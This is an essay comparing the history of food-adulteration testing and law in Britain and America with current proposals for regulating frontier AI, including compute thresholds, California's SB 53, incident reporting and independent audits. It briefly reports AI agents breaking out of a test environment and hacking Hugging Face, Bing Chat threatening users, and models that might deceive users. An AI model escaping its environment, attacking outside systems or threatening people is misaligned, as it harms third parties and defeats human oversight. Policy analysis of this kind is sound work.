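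Hehner and Angell, in *Butter Its Analysis and Adulterations*, distinguished butter from other animal fats by measuring the fatty acids that do not dissolve in water. Fats consist of fatty acids joined to glycerine. Nearly all the fatty acids in beef, mutton and pork fat are insoluble, but butter also contains butyric acid and a few related acids that dissolve. The analyst heated about three grams of purified fat with alkali to make soap, then added a mineral acid to release the fatty acids. The analyst washed these with boiling water to remove the soluble ones, then dried and weighed the rest. In one of their examples, 3.283 grams of genuine butter fat left 2.870 grams, or 87.4%. Other animal fats left about 95.5%.

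The familiar figure of 87.5% for butter comes from the second edition of the book, published in 1877. The 1874 edition gave an average of 85.85%, which was too low because the mixture had to boil for two or three hours in an open dish and some of the fat spurted out. George Turner, the public analyst for Portsmouth, suggested dissolving the fat in alcohol, which made the long boiling unnecessary. An analyst who adopted Turner's method but kept the old average as a baseline would have found about 14% foreign fat in pure butter of average composition, an error large enough to matter in court.

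With the corrected figures, each percentage point above 87.5 represents one-eighth of the way from pure butter fat to pure foreign fat:

foreign fat = (reading − 87.5) ÷ (95.5 − 87.5)

A reading of 91.5% gives 4 ÷ 8, so half of the fat is foreign. Foreign fat makes up slightly less of the whole packet, because butter is only about 85% fat. Fifty grams of butter fat come from about 59 grams of butter, so adding 50 grams of beef fat makes the mixture 46% beef fat.

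"Half" is still an estimate, since genuine butters differ. Hehner and Angell listed 35 of them, with readings from 86.1% to 88.2%, and said that an occasional sample might reach 88.5%. They therefore condemned a butter only if it gave more than 88.5%. A reading of 91.5% would mean 43% foreign fat if the original butter had been at 88.5%, and 57% if it had been at 86.1%, which is a large addition in either case.

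The margin that protected honest sellers also let small amounts of adulteration go undetected. The two men calculated that a dealer could add about 15% foreign fat to good butter without exceeding the limit, or about 25% to the butter that gave 86.1%. They did not think this mattered much in practice, because the adulterated butters they met usually contained 60% to 80% foreign fat. They knew of one fat, coconut oil, that could defeat the test altogether because it gave as low a reading as butter.

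None of the 35 genuine butters exceeded the 88.5% limit, but a sample of that size could not by itself assure a court that the false-positive rate was below about 8%. Hehner and Angell had more results than they printed, and they did try to find genuine butter that exceeded their limit. Turner fed a cow on oil cake to try to raise the reading, and four analysts tested the butter. Their results ranged from 86.2% to 87.2%, all below the limit, but that one-point spread between analysts is equivalent to 12.5% foreign fat.

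Eight samples of Normandy butter had results between 88.6% and 89.6%. Hehner and Angell decided that these were probably adulterated, partly because all eight were poor butters from one merchant. They may well have been right, but they had no guarantee either way, and leaving out samples that don't fit will always produce a tidy reference range.

The method did address a problem that the 1872 Act had made urgent. Hehner and Angell wrote that public analysts had been unwilling to risk their reputations on suspected butter, and that courts had still convicted and fined dealers although "no one could tell" how genuine and adulterated butter differed. Some of those dealers were probably guilty, but the courts had no sound way to tell which. The main scientific obstacle was an old analysis by the chemist Bromeis, which put the soluble acids at about a quarter of their true amount. Chemists had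 copied his figure from book to book, and it made the acids look too scarce to base a test on. Hehner and Angell measured the acids again because, they said, analysts in 1874 felt the need for a method more than usual.

The work had other causes besides the Act. Deelstra (2014), a history of butter fraud, dates the arrival of margarine in Europe to the late 1860s, so butter merchants would have wanted a test even without the Act. The chemist John Muter said in 1870, two years before the Act, that he hoped to publish one. The Act seems to have added a group of salaried people who had to give an opinion on butter and would look foolish if they were wrong.

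The test also came to protect defendants. Clayton's *A Butter Eighteen Years Old* describes a butter from a disputed case in 1879. Hehner's reading was 87.75%, and the butter was evidently genuine.

### How much credit the law deserves

By the end of the 1880s, according to Atkins, bread, beer and tea were virtually free of adulteration, though milk was not. Official samples probably made the trade look somewhat cleaner than it was, because shopkeepers cheated their regular customers more than strangers.

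Some contemporaries credited lower taxes for the decline in adulteration. Anthony Mundella, who had sat on the 1874 committee, argued in the Commons that lower duties had done more than the adulteration Acts. He said that if the duty on tea went back up from sixpence to two shillings a pound, adulterating tea would become profitable again. This is a good explanation for tea, although the 1875 Act also provided for customs inspectors to test it at the port. It fits bread less well, because the committee still reported alum in bread in 1874 and the improvement that Atkins describes came after the 1875 Act. Cheaper good flour could also have caused that improvement, since bakers added alum to make bad flour usable.

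The 1860 Act failed mainly because officials lacked powers and most authorities did not want to act. Chemists could already detect several common adulterants, including chicory in coffee and copper in pickles, and an instrument for checking milk had existed since 1800. Dublin had the same Act and the same chemistry as everywhere else, but in 1862 it appointed Charles Cameron as medical officer and analyst. Atkins says that over the next decade Cameron's department took five times as many milk samples as the rest of the United Kingdom combined, and that only Cameron secured many convictions. A lack of tests cannot explain that difference, and a lack of powers cannot fully explain it, because Cameron worked with the same chemistry and under the same weak law. For butter, however, the lack of a test was decisive, because even Cameron could not have proved that somebody had mixed beef fat into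 it.

The rule-first approach therefore worked in Britain, but it worked slowly and harmed some innocent people. Atkins cites research that dates effective legal enforcement to about 1880, twenty years after the first general Act. The worst injustices came after 1872, when officers could take samples and courts could punish sellers but analysts had not yet agreed on what they were looking for.

### Rules that produce evidence about AI

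In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose a way to get the evidence without first punishing people on the basis of weak tests. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how developers do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing information.

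Casper and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that the evidence will not appear by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in a lawsuit. Requiring every developer to keep such records would weaken that disincentive.

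They list 15 goals for regulation. Nine are duties to register systems or to document things such as risk assessments, security measures and shutdown procedures. Others include government AI institutes, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None requires regulators to decide in advance which risk matters most.

The 1875 Act contained such a rule. Every public analyst had to report each quarter how many samples he had tested and what he had found, and local authorities had to send copies to central government each year. These returns give historians a continuous record of adulteration from the late 1870s. The analysts were reporting on other people's food, whereas most of the AI proposals would have developers report on their own systems. For that reason, Casper and colleagues also want independent assessors, and want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with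 its competitors'.

They anticipate two objections. The first is that the paperwork would be a burden. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts of it. The second is that reporting duties would lead to tougher rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about what it consumes.

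Neither answer solves the problem that a report is only as good as the test behind it. Analysts under the 1872 Act issued many certificates about butter, and magistrates relied on them, at a time when chemists could not tell butter from a good imitation. Compulsory risk assessments based on poor evaluations could mislead regulators in the same way, and might reassure them about a dangerous model. On cost, Casper and colleagues call the harm of some unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with AI's risks to society, but they and their opponents disagree partly about how large those risks are. Registering a model is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small, but a full independent assessment of every advanced model needs a better justification.

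Scrutiny may partly solve the problem of bad reports. Analysts improved their methods for testing butter because colleagues checked their figures and defendants could dispute them. A developer's report filed with a government may never be challenged in this way, so independent assessment and comparison in court are probably more important than the amount of documentation. They were also among the least common measures when Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025. China, the EU and South Korea had partial requirements for independent risk assessment, and none of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

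## The view that regulators should inspect what they can see

People who want a test first and people who want a rule first both expect to convict sellers by analysing what they sold. A third group would rather inspect sellers' premises and records. An inspector can search a storeroom, read a temperature chart or compare a firm's purchases with its sales without knowing much chemistry. Food law has used at least four methods of this kind, with mixed results, and most current proposals for regulating AI resemble one of them.

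### Banning possession

The simplest rule is to forbid traders to keep the adulterant. In the early nineteenth century, British grocers could not legally keep chicory on their premises. An Excise officer only had to find chicory there, not prove that the grocer had put it in the coffee. Chicory is also much easier to recognise before it is mixed with coffee.

The Excise brought many prosecutions under this rule, and grocers appealed to the Treasury for relief, which suggests the rule was hurting them. In 1832 the Treasury let them sell chicory unmixed. After that, finding chicory in a shop no longer proved an offence, and officers had to show what was in the coffee itself.

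An Act of 1816 did the same for beer. Some brewers used cocculus indicus, a poisonous berry that made weak beer seem stronger. The Act fined a brewer £200 for having it and a druggist £500 for supplying it to a brewer. Friedrich Accum's treatise of 1820 lists convictions of both brewers and druggists, so the Act had some effect. Accum also explained that druggists evaded the Act by boiling the berries down to a "black extract" that they claimed was for tanners and dyers.

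A possession ban works best when the trader has no honest use for the substance. Nobody could forbid a dairyman to keep water, and a grocer without chicory could grind peas instead, as some did in 1818. Margarine was a harder case, because it was a legitimate food and the butter test of the 1870s could miss an addition of about 15%. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1899* therefore let dealers keep margarine but required manufacturers and wholesalers to record the quantity and destination of every consignment and show the register to government inspectors. A missing or false entry could bring a £10 fine, or £50 for a repeat offence. Inspectors could then question a butter merchant who took in a ton of margarine a week and sold none under that name, even if the analyst found nothing wrong with his butter.

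### Passing liability up the chain

A shopkeeper may not know what a supplier has put in the food. Under the 1875 Act, shopkeepers could avoid conviction by proving that they had bought the food with a written warranty of its quality, had no reason to doubt it and had sold the food unchanged. The prosecutor could then pursue the supplier for giving a false warranty. An analyst still had to show that the food was bad, but the warranty helped establish who in the supply chain was responsible, which no analysis could show.

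A warranty was also useful to a dishonest dealer, particularly if it came from someone the court could not reach. The 1899 Act tightened the rules. Defendants had to produce the warranty within seven days of receiving the summons and name the supplier. A foreign warranty counted only if the defendant believed it and had taken reasonable steps to check it. Suppliers who gave false warranties faced fines of up to £100 by the third offence, unless they could show they had reason to believe the warranties were true.

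Nobody seems to have measured how often warranties led a court to the guilty supplier. In the Food Safety Act 1990, Parliament replaced the warranty defence with one of "due diligence", so a retailer who relied only on a supplier's word was no longer protected. Supermarkets responded by sending auditors into their suppliers' factories.

The warranty survives as certificates of analysis, which food manufacturers send to customers with each batch. The Peanut Corporation of America sent certificates stating that its products were free of salmonella when it had not tested them, or when a test had found the bacteria. American health officials linked the resulting outbreak, in 2008 and 2009, to more than 700 illnesses and nine deaths. In 2015 a judge sentenced the company's former chief executive to 28 years in prison.

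### Controlling the factory

Hazard analysis and critical control points, known as HACCP, grew out of the Pillsbury company's work on food for American astronauts in the 1960s. Pillsbury found that it could not guarantee safety by testing the finished food. Suppose one portion in 1,000 is contaminated and a laboratory tests 60 of them. Its chance of finding a bad one is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.06, or 6%

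For a 95% chance it would have to test about 3,000 portions, and nobody can eat a portion that the laboratory has used up.

A HACCP plan moves the checking into the factory. The manufacturer

1. lists the hazards,
2. finds the steps at which it can control them,
3. sets a limit for each step,
4. monitors the step,
5. decides in advance what to do when a reading falls outside the limit,
6. checks from time to time that the whole system works, and
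7. keeps records of all this.

The main step in a dairy is pasteurisation, and a common limit is 72°C for at least 15 seconds. An inspector can check last Tuesday's milk by looking at that day's temperature chart, even after people have drunk the milk.

The evidence is better for HACCP than for the other devices. American meat and poultry plants had to adopt it in stages between 1998 and 2000. Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, of the US Department of Agriculture, reported in 2012 that the share of chicken carcasses with salmonella had fallen by 56% between 1995 and 2000. They estimated that this prevented about 190,000 illnesses a year, though the range was 37,000 to 560,000. The fall cannot all be attributed to HACCP, because the same regulation also introduced government salmonella tests.

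A business can have a HACCP plan and ignore it. In 2005 an outbreak of the bacterium *E. coli* O157 in south Wales made 157 people ill, most of them children, and killed a five-year-old boy. The source was cooked meat that a butcher, William Tudor, had supplied to schools. A public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington found that Tudor had used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat, falsified records and lied to inspectors. The inspectors had visited before the outbreak but had not stopped him.

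### Certifying what no assay can confirm

No laboratory test can show that a carrot is organic, because the word describes how a farmer grew it. Tests can detect synthetic pesticides, but a carrot without any may have been grown with synthetic fertiliser, and one with a trace may have caught spray from the next field. Certifiers therefore visit the farm, usually once a year, and compare its fields and accounts with a plan the farmer has filed.

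Most certified growers seem to follow the rules on pesticides. The US Department of Agriculture tested 571 samples of organic produce in 2010 and 2011 and found no detectable residue in 57% of them. Only 4% had more residue than the organic rules allow.

Grain has been more of a problem. Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, had organic certification for some of his land. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold at least $142 million of grain as organic, but most of it was ordinary corn and soybeans. Federal prosecutors calculated that his sales in 2016 equaled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. In 2019 he was sentenced to just over ten years in prison.

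Simple arithmetic can expose this kind of fraud. A farm with 1,000 certified acres and a yield of 120 bushels an acre grows 120,000 bushels, so it cannot honestly sell 500,000. But someone has to compare the acreage with the sales, and a certifier who sees only part of a business may never do so. American rules that took effect in 2024 require certifiers to make this comparison and to trace a sample of products through the supply chain.

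### Counting the computation

An AI regulator can also look at ingredients. Training an advanced model takes many chips and a lot of electricity and money, which are hard to hide. According to Caputo (2025), governments can see which companies are using more of these resources and can roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be from "scaling laws", which relate resources to performance. That makes the amount of computation, or compute, a convenient proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the rule is really about.

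California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that figure with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold.

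Suppose the developer also spent 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a version it abandoned halfway. The project exceeds the threshold only if those operations count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some earlier proposals, which would leave out discarded branches and repeated computations, would let developers hide a substantial part of their work.

The larger problem is that compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do, even with better accounting. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss o1 and its much smaller version, o1-mini, which OpenAI released around the time of the veto. o1 improved when it had more computing time to work on each question. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training had almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. Like the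 grocer who ground peas, a developer can get the same effect by means that the rule does not mention, such as more computing time per question.

Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, was nearing the limits of scaling. That conclusion was premature, since pretraining kept improving in 2026. But progress that comes from better methods rather than more compute also weakens compute as a proxy. Legislators can at least revise the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the one in the EU's AI Act, whereas California's current law requires only an annual reassessment.

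### Safety plans and incident reports

The current law is SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold and put its most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks the law or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

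*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, but it gives public bodies the power to check. Under HACCP, similarly, the factory writes the plan and the inspector reads the charts. New York and Illinois have since passed comparable laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), though the details differ. For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

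The incident rule failed an early trial when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a critical incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a software company may involve none of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the first one. Requiring reports only after somebody is hurt defeats much of the purpose, since most industries learn from near misses what is about to go wrong.

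The law also relies on employees to reveal when a company departs from its published plan. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

A more basic weakness is that the companies set their own limits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A dairy that set its own limits could heat its milk to 50°C, which is too low to pasteurize it, and still pass every inspection if it kept perfect charts.

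CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports on new state laws that set standards for third-party audits, which the governor's office calls the first in the country. These auditors will be in much the same position as organic certifiers, and the Constant case suggests they should look at the whole business, not only the part the developer chooses to show them.

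### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than try to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They think AI is closer to banking than to drugs. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs one by one. A safe financial product can become risky at any moment if the bank fails, which is why much of financial law regulates the bank. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and no examination of a model would reveal either.

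The best argument for this view is about incentives. A rule that takes effect when a developer discovers a dangerous ability would discourage developers from looking for one, just as fines for failed tests discourage testing. A rule based on a company's budget would avoid this problem, because the budget is the same whatever the tests find.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at this level that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models that developers can build on small budgets, because a rule for large companies would miss those models.

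In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, whereas the 1875 Act protected shopkeepers who held a supplier's written warranty. Because buyers would have to keep checking that their models were registered, the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

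Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to put inspectors inside the laboratory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the most advanced development

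Evaluators who work inside a company can compare its published reports with what the staff are doing, whereas an outside reader can judge only whether the reports are plausible. Tudor's inspectors might have learned more from a week in his shop than from his paperwork. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, so it could also end the arrangement.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to follow these rules, but it might also gain if they burdened its competitors more. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside the company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that federal legislation has largely stalled but may move when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

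Even this approach needs a test that regulators do not have. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To block a model under this proposal, an official would have to predict the harm it would cause.

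### Could there be an FDA for AI?

Several politicians and AI executives have suggested licensing advanced models the way the FDA licenses drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. They argue that it works for drugs because of conditions that advanced AI does not yet meet.

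The risks of drugs are measurable. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its probability. For AI, nobody has a settled list of what could go wrong, let alone estimates of how likely each failure is. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests covered only the scenarios their designers had thought of, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

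The regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing. It is hard to run a clinical trial in secret, because hospitals, funders and patients all take part. But an AI developer can train and test a model on its own computers, and somebody else can modify it later. Observation also takes staff, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble once a product is on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

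The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more favourable to the FDA, though it does not call for copying the agency. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, sees the FDA mainly as a way to produce information. Companies knew little about how their drugs worked until they had to provide evidence to sell them, which is the rule-first argument applied to drugs.

The two works disagree less than their tone suggests. AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit particular applications of AI, such as a system that reads medical scans, much better than the general-purpose models underneath, whose harms may be impossible to list in advance. Carpenter and Ezell accept that regulation can improve science, and point out that American drug law at first gave regulators no power to block most drugs before sale. But the FDA's demands worked partly because pharmacology and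 statistics were advancing at the same time. A regulator that makes a company pay for experiments cannot be sure they will answer the question.

### What a record can prove

The objection to all these measures is that records show that somebody followed a procedure, not that the product is safe. A developer could publish a careful framework, report every incident on time, pass its audit and still release a model that deceives its users.

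The usual reply is that a record can be good evidence of safety if somebody has already tested the procedure. A dairy's temperature chart is good evidence because microbiologists have measured what 72°C does to bacteria. HACCP still requires testing, but of the process rather than every carton, so one set of experiments can serve thousands of dairies for decades. AI safety has hardly any tested limits like this. No one has shown that a particular training method or review procedure reliably produces a model that will not deceive people, so a record that a developer followed one is much weaker evidence than the dairy's chart.

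The reply is stronger when the offence is about conduct. Selling grain from uncertified fields as organic is fraud even if the grain is harmless, and prosecutors can prove it from the farm's accounts. Similarly, a court can establish from documents and witnesses that a developer skipped a test it promised to run, or hid an incident, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. False paperwork is also often easier to prove than the danger it conceals. In its policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) rightly acknowledges that disclosure is not sufficient alone, but argues that it gives governments and the public a record of what models can do and how companies manage the risks.

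## Whether tests or politics set the date of American food law

If food laws have usually followed new tests, the view that a rule needs a test first is easier to defend. The United States is the best place to check, because economists have studied its food laws statistically. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900. Congress passed its first general food law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act, in 1906 and replaced it in 1938. New tests explain little about these dates, but they explain more about what the laws contained and which parts officials could enforce.

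### Chemistry made the fraud as well as the test

Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, has studied these laws for more than twenty years. His overview of American food regulation points out that analytical chemistry helped people both adulterate food and detect adulteration. Manufacturers could dilute maple syrup with cheap glucose and hide decay with preservatives without customers tasting the difference, while chemists got better at detecting these practices.

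Chemistry also produced cheap foods that were fraudulent only if they were mislabeled. Margarine reached America in the early 1870s, and a baking powder made with alum undercut the older kind made with cream of tartar. Dairy farmers and cream of tartar companies then wanted laws against these products. So even if tests and laws both multiplied in the 1880s, the tests may not have caused the laws. The new products could have led to both, because chemists had more to detect and farmers had new competition to complain about.

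Government chemists first had to agree on their methods, and in 1884 state and federal chemists founded the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists to do so. They began with fertiliser, because two official laboratories could report different figures for the same sack, and later moved on to food. An agreed method can still be wrong, but with one in place a defendant has a harder time finding a second official chemist with a different answer.

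One of the founders was Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture. From 1887 to 1902 his staff published *Foods and Food Adulterants*, a ten-part bulletin that covered the food supply product by product, including butter, spices, lard and canned vegetables.

The department also hired a writer, Alexander Wedderburn, to produce a version for ordinary readers. In his 1892 *Special Report on the Extent and Character of Food Adulterations*, he wrote that adulteration was "generally fraudulent rather than dangerous". He thought it affected at least 15% of all food, while a trade paper, the *American Grocer*, said 2%. Neither had a random sample of the nation's food. But Wedderburn reported that Massachusetts had been collecting and analysing samples for an average of $1.79 each, so chemists could detect common frauds cheaply fourteen years before Congress acted.

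### Why the states acted

Law (2003), in *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, compared two explanations for the state laws. One is that traditional producers wanted to keep cheap substitutes off the market. The other is that buyers could not tell what they were getting, so a labelling law they trusted would help both buyers and honest sellers.

Law tested these explanations with state figures on food prices and consumption. In principle, a law that only kept out competitors would make people pay more and buy less, while a law that reassured people who had been avoiding butter for fear of getting margarine could lead them to buy more butter, even at a higher price. Law found that the evidence fitted the second explanation better. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, adds that states were more likely to adopt a law where traditional food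 makers and concerned consumers were stronger. Producers mattered under either explanation, because dairy farmers also gain from honest margarine labels.

This research offers little direct evidence about the role of chemistry. A chemist in Ohio could read the same bulletins as one in Massachusetts, so the availability of a test cannot explain why one state acted years before another. It may explain why people thought a law was worth having, because a state chemist could detect adulteration that shoppers couldn't.

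The state laws also suggest that passing a rule does not reliably lead to a test. Only about half of them assigned enforcement to a particular agency. The others were mostly symbolic, and a state that hired no chemists was unlikely to develop new testing methods.

### Two votes in the Senate

According to the FDA's *Part I*, a history of the 1906 Act, members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879. Each bill tended to offend some trade. Cottonseed oil producers, whose oil went into cheap lard, stopped a bill in the House in 1892. By 1900, any wording that satisfied one set of baking powder companies angered the other.

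Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, asked what broke the deadlock. They found only two recorded Senate votes to compare. On 3 March 1903, 32% of the senators voting supported considering a food and drug bill. On 21 February 1906, 71% supported the bill that became the Act. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how features of a senator's state changed the probability of a yes vote, holding party, ideology and other factors constant.

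The study measured the strength of organised reformers by the dues that residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which disliked patent medicines because many contained alcohol. The table converts the results into percentage points. For medicines and dues, it shows the effect of being one standard deviation above the average state.

| Feature of the senator's state | Change in chance of a yes, 1903 | Change in chance of a yes, 1906 |
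|---|---|---|
| More patent medicine production | −12 | −3 (could be chance) |
| Produced blended whiskey | −13 | −2 (could be chance) |
| Produced straight whiskey | +42 | +39 |
| More temperance dues | +5 (could be chance) | +15 |

Between the votes, in October 1905, *Collier's* magazine began publishing Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Congress received a large number of petitions. According to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act*, President Theodore Roosevelt asked for a law on 5 December, and senators and representatives had bills ready the next day. Law and Libecap conclude that the journalism made reformers more effective and made it politically damaging for senators to side with the medicine makers.

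The conclusion is plausible, but two votes are not much evidence. The apparent rise in the reformers' influence could be chance. On the statistical model's scale, the estimate for temperance dues grew from 1.30 to 3.87, with standard errors of 0.95 and 1.34. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The result for blended whiskey rests on three states, or six Senate seats. The Senate also passed the 1906 bill by 63 votes to 4, so most of the senators the study counts as not voting yes evidently did not vote. Some of the 1906 results may therefore reflect which senators turned up.

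Roosevelt is another possible explanation. Being a Republican made little difference in 1903 but raised the chance of a yes vote by 38 percentage points in 1906. Law and Libecap attribute this to Roosevelt's efforts after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meat plants. A socialist newspaper had already serialised the novel, but the book came out days after the Senate vote. It could have had more influence on the House, which voted in June.

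The study has no variable for chemistry, but it helps to rule out a new test as the cause, because Wiley's bulletins already contained methods for detecting the common frauds in 1903. The chemists contributed mainly to the campaign in those three years. Wiley's bureau supplied analyses of patent medicines to groups that wanted evidence, and he spoke regularly at women's clubs. He also ran well-publicised experiments on food preservatives, but Law and Libecap found no clear effect of the number of manufacturers using preservatives in a state on either vote.

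Whiskey shows how little a chemical finding could matter. Makers of straight whiskey aged it in barrels, while their competitors flavoured neutral spirit to taste similar. The straight distillers accused these competitors of using poisons such as strychnine. In Econlib's *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics* (2025), the economist Daniel Smith reports that he and Macy Scheck found 25 chemical tests of whiskey in newspapers from 1850 to 1906, few of which detected poison. The straight distillers still got much of what they wanted in 1909, when President Taft reserved the word "straight" for their product.

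Twenty-five newspaper reports are a small sample of a national market. Labels also had a purpose besides safety, because someone who pays for aged whiskey and gets flavoured spirit has been cheated even if the spirit is harmless.

### Enforcing the Act

According to the FDA, the 1906 Act allowed officials only to seize goods or prosecute sellers. Neither deterred manufacturers much. In *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act* (1933), Hayes and Ruff calculated that the average fine had been less than $66, and they could find only two jail sentences. The agency complained that some firms treated fines as a licence fee. It estimated that testing every interstate shipment of flour and butter would cost more than its annual budget.

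A good analysis might not persuade a jury either. In one batch of published cases from March 1933, Hayes and Ruff counted 44 prosecutions. Only three went to a jury, and all three ended in acquittal. A Buffalo jury had earlier found for a local cannery whose cherries the government wanted to condemn. In a note to the judge, the jurors accused the managers of gross carelessness but said many of the shareholders were local farmers who would suffer.

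Law (2006), in *How do Regulators Regulate?*, studied enforcement from 1907 to 1938 and argued that the agency succeeded only where it had something to offer firms, because it could do little to deter them. For example, from 1934 it supervised the packing of Gulf coast shrimp, and packers could put its name on the label. Its scientists also showed companies how to improve canned food and poultry. The evidence is consistent with this argument, though the companies that accepted help may have wanted to improve anyway. If Law is right, the government's laboratories were useful for helping honest producers as well as for producing evidence for trials.

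The Act did lead to at least one important test. Once tomatoes have become ketchup, nobody can see whether they were rotten. Burton Howard, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry's microscope laboratory, worked out how to measure the mould in the finished sauce. The FDA calls his method indispensable for proving adulteration in court. People who want the rule to come before the test would predict this, and it happened where the government had a laboratory and a duty to bring cases.

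Patent medicines largely escaped the Act, although the scandal over them had done much to get it passed. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress amended the Act the next year to cover such claims, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which chemical analysis of the medicine could not show.

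### Finding a substance and proving harm

The Act banned an added poison only if it "may render such article injurious to health". An analyst can show that a substance is present by testing the food alone. Whether the substance does harm also depends on how much people eat, for how long, and how healthy they already are, and a more sensitive test of the food can't measure those things.

Wiley tried to answer them by feeding preservatives to people. In 1902 he recruited twelve young men, mostly from his department, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. For each substance he

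1. fed them ordinary meals for a while and recorded their weight and health,
2. added the preservative in rising doses,
3. returned them to ordinary meals, and
4. weighed what they ate and analysed what they excreted throughout.

Harvey Wiley began with borax, which packers used on meat and butter. At first he hid it in the butter, but his volunteers guessed where it was and stopped eating butter, so he gave it to them in capsules. He concluded that even half a gram a day was too much to take regularly. But the men knew when they were swallowing borax, and he had no comparison group taking empty capsules, so worry may have caused some of their headaches and loss of appetite. The trial also included only twelve healthy young men, so it could not show how borax would affect a sick child.

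Manufacturers objected to Wiley's conclusions, and Roosevelt had a board of outside scientists appointed under the chemist Ira Remsen. The board ran its own feeding trials on another preservative, sodium benzoate, and found small amounts harmless. The department then allowed benzoate. Both sides could measure it in food but disagreed about its effects on people.

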